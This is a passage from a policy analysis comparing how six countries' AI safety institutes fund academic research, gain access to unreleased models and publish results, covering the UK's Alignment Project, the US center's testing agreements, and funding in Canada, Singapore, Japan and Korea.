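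Governments, charities, investors and companies all help fund the project. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists funders including the Canadian institute, CIFAR, Australia's safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

AI developers are thus paying for some of the research on how to control their own products. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, says that each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so developers could favour projects that suit them. OpenAI probably had less influence on the first round, since the institute announced it as a funder five months after applications closed. OpenAI says it wants outsiders to pursue independent approaches to alignment because nobody yet knows which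 approaches will last.

Applicants began with a short outline, including up to 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget. The institute invited 101 teams to write full proposals and gave each a "research sponsor" from its own staff, who helped improve the methods and costings. To avoid favouritism, the sponsors took no part in the final assessment. At most 7.5 per cent of all applicants won an award, but 59 per cent of the teams invited to write full proposals did.

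According to the UK government, Yoshua Bengio is on the project's advisory board. One of the 60 awards went to his non-profit, LawZero. The board may not have chosen the winners, and the institute promised to consider conflicts of interest during assessment, but it didn't explain in its announcement how it handled this one.

The government also promised up to £5 million in AWS credits for computing. If 60 projects shared the full amount equally, each would receive about £83,000, whereas a Canadian Catalyst Project from March 2026 can spend at most C$14,000 a year on computing. Teams may also receive credits to use commercial models through a paid interface. These credits let a team send many more requests, but they don't switch off a model's safeguards.

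The terms are less generous in other ways. Doctoral students can't lead a project unless the university employs them, and the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small non-profit needs enough cash to start work. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last six to 24 months, or four to six months if the institute funds them directly. Researchers own their results but must let the project use them for free. The funders decide on any limits to publication case by case, so academics should agree on these before they sign.

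Much of the research needs no special access to models. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember and forget about its users. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Developers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions current optimisers will reach. The Stanford team's method should reach them with known probabilities, which could make it easier to steer training towards safer models.

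The institute announced in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. According to a later statement on the project's website, a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. CIFAR has much less money, but its agreement with the Canadian government gives academics more certainty about future calls.

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 to universities and non-profits worldwide, for research on problems such as cyberattacks and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The UK government put the total at £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects at the sizes offered. The AI Security Institute originally planned to pay winners only on completion, but changed to monthly payments after complaints about cash flow, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. The institute's *Grants* suggests that winners' research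 could feed into its own model tests. That would give academics some influence over how the institute tests models they can't use themselves.

The Systemic Safety Grants pay for research on how society can cope with AI in places such as hospitals, courts and workplaces. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before the institute chose 20. The organisers also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist by lot, which can be fairer when proposals are too close in quality for reviewers to rank reliably.

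A British organisation must lead each systemic project, but it can give partners abroad up to 30 per cent of the money (£60,000 of a £200,000 award). One winning team includes the University of Oxford, McGill University and Mila in Montréal. The publication rules for these grants are clearer than the Alignment Project's. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) requires winners to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and to release any software under an open-source licence.

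The whole systemic programme was worth £8.5 million, according to BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*. That leaves £4.5 million after the first phase. The institute planned to use the first projects to find subjects for larger grants in a second phase, but it is unclear whether that phase has begun.

### What the UK institute sees for itself

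The institute's own staff work with models that its grant holders can't access. Beaumont (2025), the director at the time, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that they had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. In tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, they found dozens of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications.

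One subject of that partnership is whether people can monitor a model by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Academics can do similar work on open-weight models, but would need the developer's help to study a closed model that shows users only a summary of its reasoning or none of it.

The institute publishes software for testing models, including Inspect and ControlArena, which academics around the world use. In late 2025 it also published a report on trends in the abilities of advanced models, based on two years of its own tests. Academics can read the institute's conclusions, but they can't rerun the tests on a model that is still secret.

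Grant holders in the Alignment Project may get a little more from the institute, because its alignment team can advise them throughout a project. A sponsor who has seen how unreleased models fail could steer a team away from a method that no longer works, but might have to do so without explaining why if the evidence came from a confidential test.

The institute itself isn't guaranteed access either. In September 2026, Anthropic left it out of testing before a release for the first time, according to ITPro.

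### The US center's testing agreements

The US center has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and the center has since renegotiated the terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the center had carried out more than 40 evaluations.

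The three newer agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may also supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

The center gets US$10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. One director had lost the job within days of his April appointment, and his successor resigned a few months later.

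The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press contrasts this with American car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish the results. Losing the center's publications may matter as much to academics as the lack of model access, because a published evaluation at least shows them which dangers the center looked for and what it found.

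Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Outsiders will find it hard to judge who is right while the results stay private. The White House has also not published the voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

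The center launched a consortium with outside organisations in 2024. The consortium's current status is unclear, as is whether the center awards research grants. The center couldn't afford to match the grants of the UK's Alignment Project, whose £27 million is more than three times the center's annual budget.

American academics can also get money for safety research from other sources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund that gave more than US$5 million to 11 recipients in one round, an average of over US$450,000 each. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the California Institute of Technology among them, for work on detecting biological threats. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the British institute, has made awards to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford, so it is supporting academics in the country where most of the leading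 developers are based.

### The six countries side by side

The table converts annual totals at rounded, illustrative rates of US$1.35 to the pound, US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar and US$0.78 to the Singapore dollar. An error of 10 per cent in any of these rates wouldn't change the order of the countries.

| Country | Research money a year | Typical award | Computing power for academics | Institute's access to unreleased models | Access passed to academics | Publication of results |
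|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Up to US$24 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Cloud credits | Yes, with gaps in 2026 | None offered | Trends report, papers and tools |
| United States | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Stopped by November 2026 |
| Canada | US$4.4 million | C$70,000 to C$100,000 a year | Up to 20 per cent of a Catalyst award | Unknown | None offered | Generally public for CIFAR projects |
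| Singapore | Up to US$2.2 million | Up to S$2 million over three years | Sandboxes, when available | Unknown | None mentioned | Joint tests, often without model names |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Some, through JAI-Trust | Unknown | None offered | Tools and data sets |
| Korea | Unknown | None described | Amount unspecified | Unknown | None mentioned | Model evaluations private until mid-2026 |

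The British figure of £18 million a year is the total for the three programmes (£27 million, £5 million and £4 million) divided over two years. It is an upper estimate, since the Challenge Fund may not have spent all its money. It also includes contributions from companies and other governments.

In Canada, C$27 million is available over the 4.4 years of CIFAR's agreement, or about C$6.1 million a year, but CIFAR has so far awarded much less. In Singapore, the centre's safety-related grants are worth at most S$14 million over its five years of funding, or S$2.8 million a year, excluding the centre's own research.

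Singapore may be making as great an effort as the United Kingdom for its size. The yearly sums come to roughly 35 US cents a person in the United Kingdom (about 69 million people), 11 cents in Canada (41 million) and 37 cents in Singapore (six million). But a laboratory pays the same for chips in any country, so researchers benefit more from a large total than from a large amount per person.

The full texts of most agreements with developers aren't public, so the four institutes marked "unknown" in the column on unreleased models may still have access.

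### Does a bigger budget explain the differences?

Budget explains some of the difference in grants. The Associated Press' comparison implies that the UK institute has about US$80 million a year. That lets it test models itself and still fund outside researchers, and its programmes are the largest of those with known totals.

The difference between Canada and Singapore is harder to explain in this way. Their institutes started with similar sums, about US$36 million and US$39 million over five years. Yet Singapore's largest award is roughly US$1.56 million, while the largest Catalyst award of March 2026 is US$101,000. Singapore's largest award also exceeds the Alignment Project's usual limit of £1 million.

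Singapore's funders favoured projects that industry could use, which often means building something, while Canada's CIFAR wanted to try out risky ideas cheaply. A larger Canadian budget might fund many more small grants without giving any one team enough to train a model.

An institute's budget does not explain its access to models well. The US center has about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, but five leading developers have agreed to let it test their models. American officials also reportedly asked to see some of the newest models before the British did.

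### Does it help to have developers at home?

The location of developers explains the American case better. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and Google, which owns DeepMind, are all American. They have strong reasons to cooperate with a government that can restrict their exports.

DeepMind, which is based in London, has let the UK institute test its models, but so have OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in the United States. Beaumont attributes developers' cooperation to the quality of the institute's tests. He had an interest in saying so as the institute's director, but the explanation is plausible. A developer gets more from a tester who can find faults that its own staff missed, and the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and DeepMind. Japan's and Korea's institutes each had only about 30 people in early 2026.

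An institute in a country with few leading AI developers may therefore gain access through its expertise, but the government of a developer's home country can still take that access away.

Having a developer at home has not been enough for Canada or Korea. Canada has Cohere, but the clearest example of Cohere working with a safety institute is in the UK. Beaumont reports that the UK government's agreement with the company includes a commitment to work with his institute. Cohere may have made similar promises in Canada, but if so, researchers get none of the benefit through CIFAR's Catalyst call.

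Korean academics have gained a little more from Naver, whose staff they can meet through the safety consortium. But anyone in Korea or abroad can download both Naver's and Google's open models.

Domestic developers such as Cohere and Naver could still help by lending a closed model with reduced safeguards to a few universities under a standard contract. Neither Canada nor Korea has clearly tried this. The academics would learn to handle such a model securely, and the institute could point to their record when asking an American developer for the same access. The model might be less capable than the newest American ones, which would make a first experiment less risky.

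Six countries are too few to separate the effects of budget, staff and location. Britain also started early, and the promises developers made to it at Bletchley Park may have mattered as much as money.

Despite these advantages, academics have not gained access to closed models through the British grants. Even if Canada or Korea doubled its institute's budget, the academics it funds would probably still need to ask developers for access themselves.

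### Have the smaller institutes chosen the right research?

Supporters of the smaller institutes' approach can argue that they study what larger institutes neglect, such as local languages, social effects and standards. The argument is strongest for languages, since no title among the 20 Systemic Safety Grants mentions a language other than English. A British team would be unlikely to think of testing a model on Korean *jeonse* fraud or the Japanese "ore-ore" scam.

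The larger UK and US institutes have done some work on languages, since both helped to lead the network's joint tests. But the multilingual test depended on partners such as Japan, Korea and Singapore to check the prompts and answers, which takes local knowledge that is hard to buy in London or Washington, even with a large budget.

The claim about social effects is weaker. The UK's Systemic Safety Grants include projects on union workers, disinformation during security incidents and AI in judicial decisions, and the last of these overlaps with Canada's network on fake evidence in court. The UK institute also studied AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants and published the results in *Science*. A Canadian team with C$70,000 a year can't match that sample size, but it can run a different kind of study. The Toronto researchers, for example, plan to follow the same voters through repeated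 conversations.

The US center is part of NIST, whose main work is measurement and standards, so standards are unlikely to be neglected there. But the center has stopped publishing, which leaves companies little to follow. AIST's guidelines are public, and a firm can apply them without knowing anything about an unreleased model.

Critics can reply that research without access to the newest models lags behind AI development. A minister deciding whether next month's model is dangerous can't learn much from the multilingual test's scores for two models from 2024.

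How much this criticism matters depends on the research question. Scores soon go out of date, but the network's warnings about automated judges should last longer. The economics and mathematics in the Alignment Project don't depend on the latest model either. The criticism is most serious for research on dangerous abilities, such as hacking, because a new model may do what the last one couldn't.

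Supporters and critics can both be right, because the smaller institutes don't have to give up language research to get model access. CIFAR's grant for a study of Nigerian Pidgin doesn't interfere with a negotiation between Canadian officials and OpenAI. But if the institutes concentrate on open models, their researchers could miss out on experience with unreleased models under strict security, and without it they will be less ready when a developer offers one.

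The institutes could also exchange tests for results. For example, the Japanese institute could give JAI-Trust's secret evaluation questions to the UK institute, which would run them on an unreleased model and send back the scores. Japanese academics would learn how the newest models perform in their language without needing access to the models. The developer would have to agree to share the scores, and the Japanese institute would have to trust the UK institute to keep the questions private.
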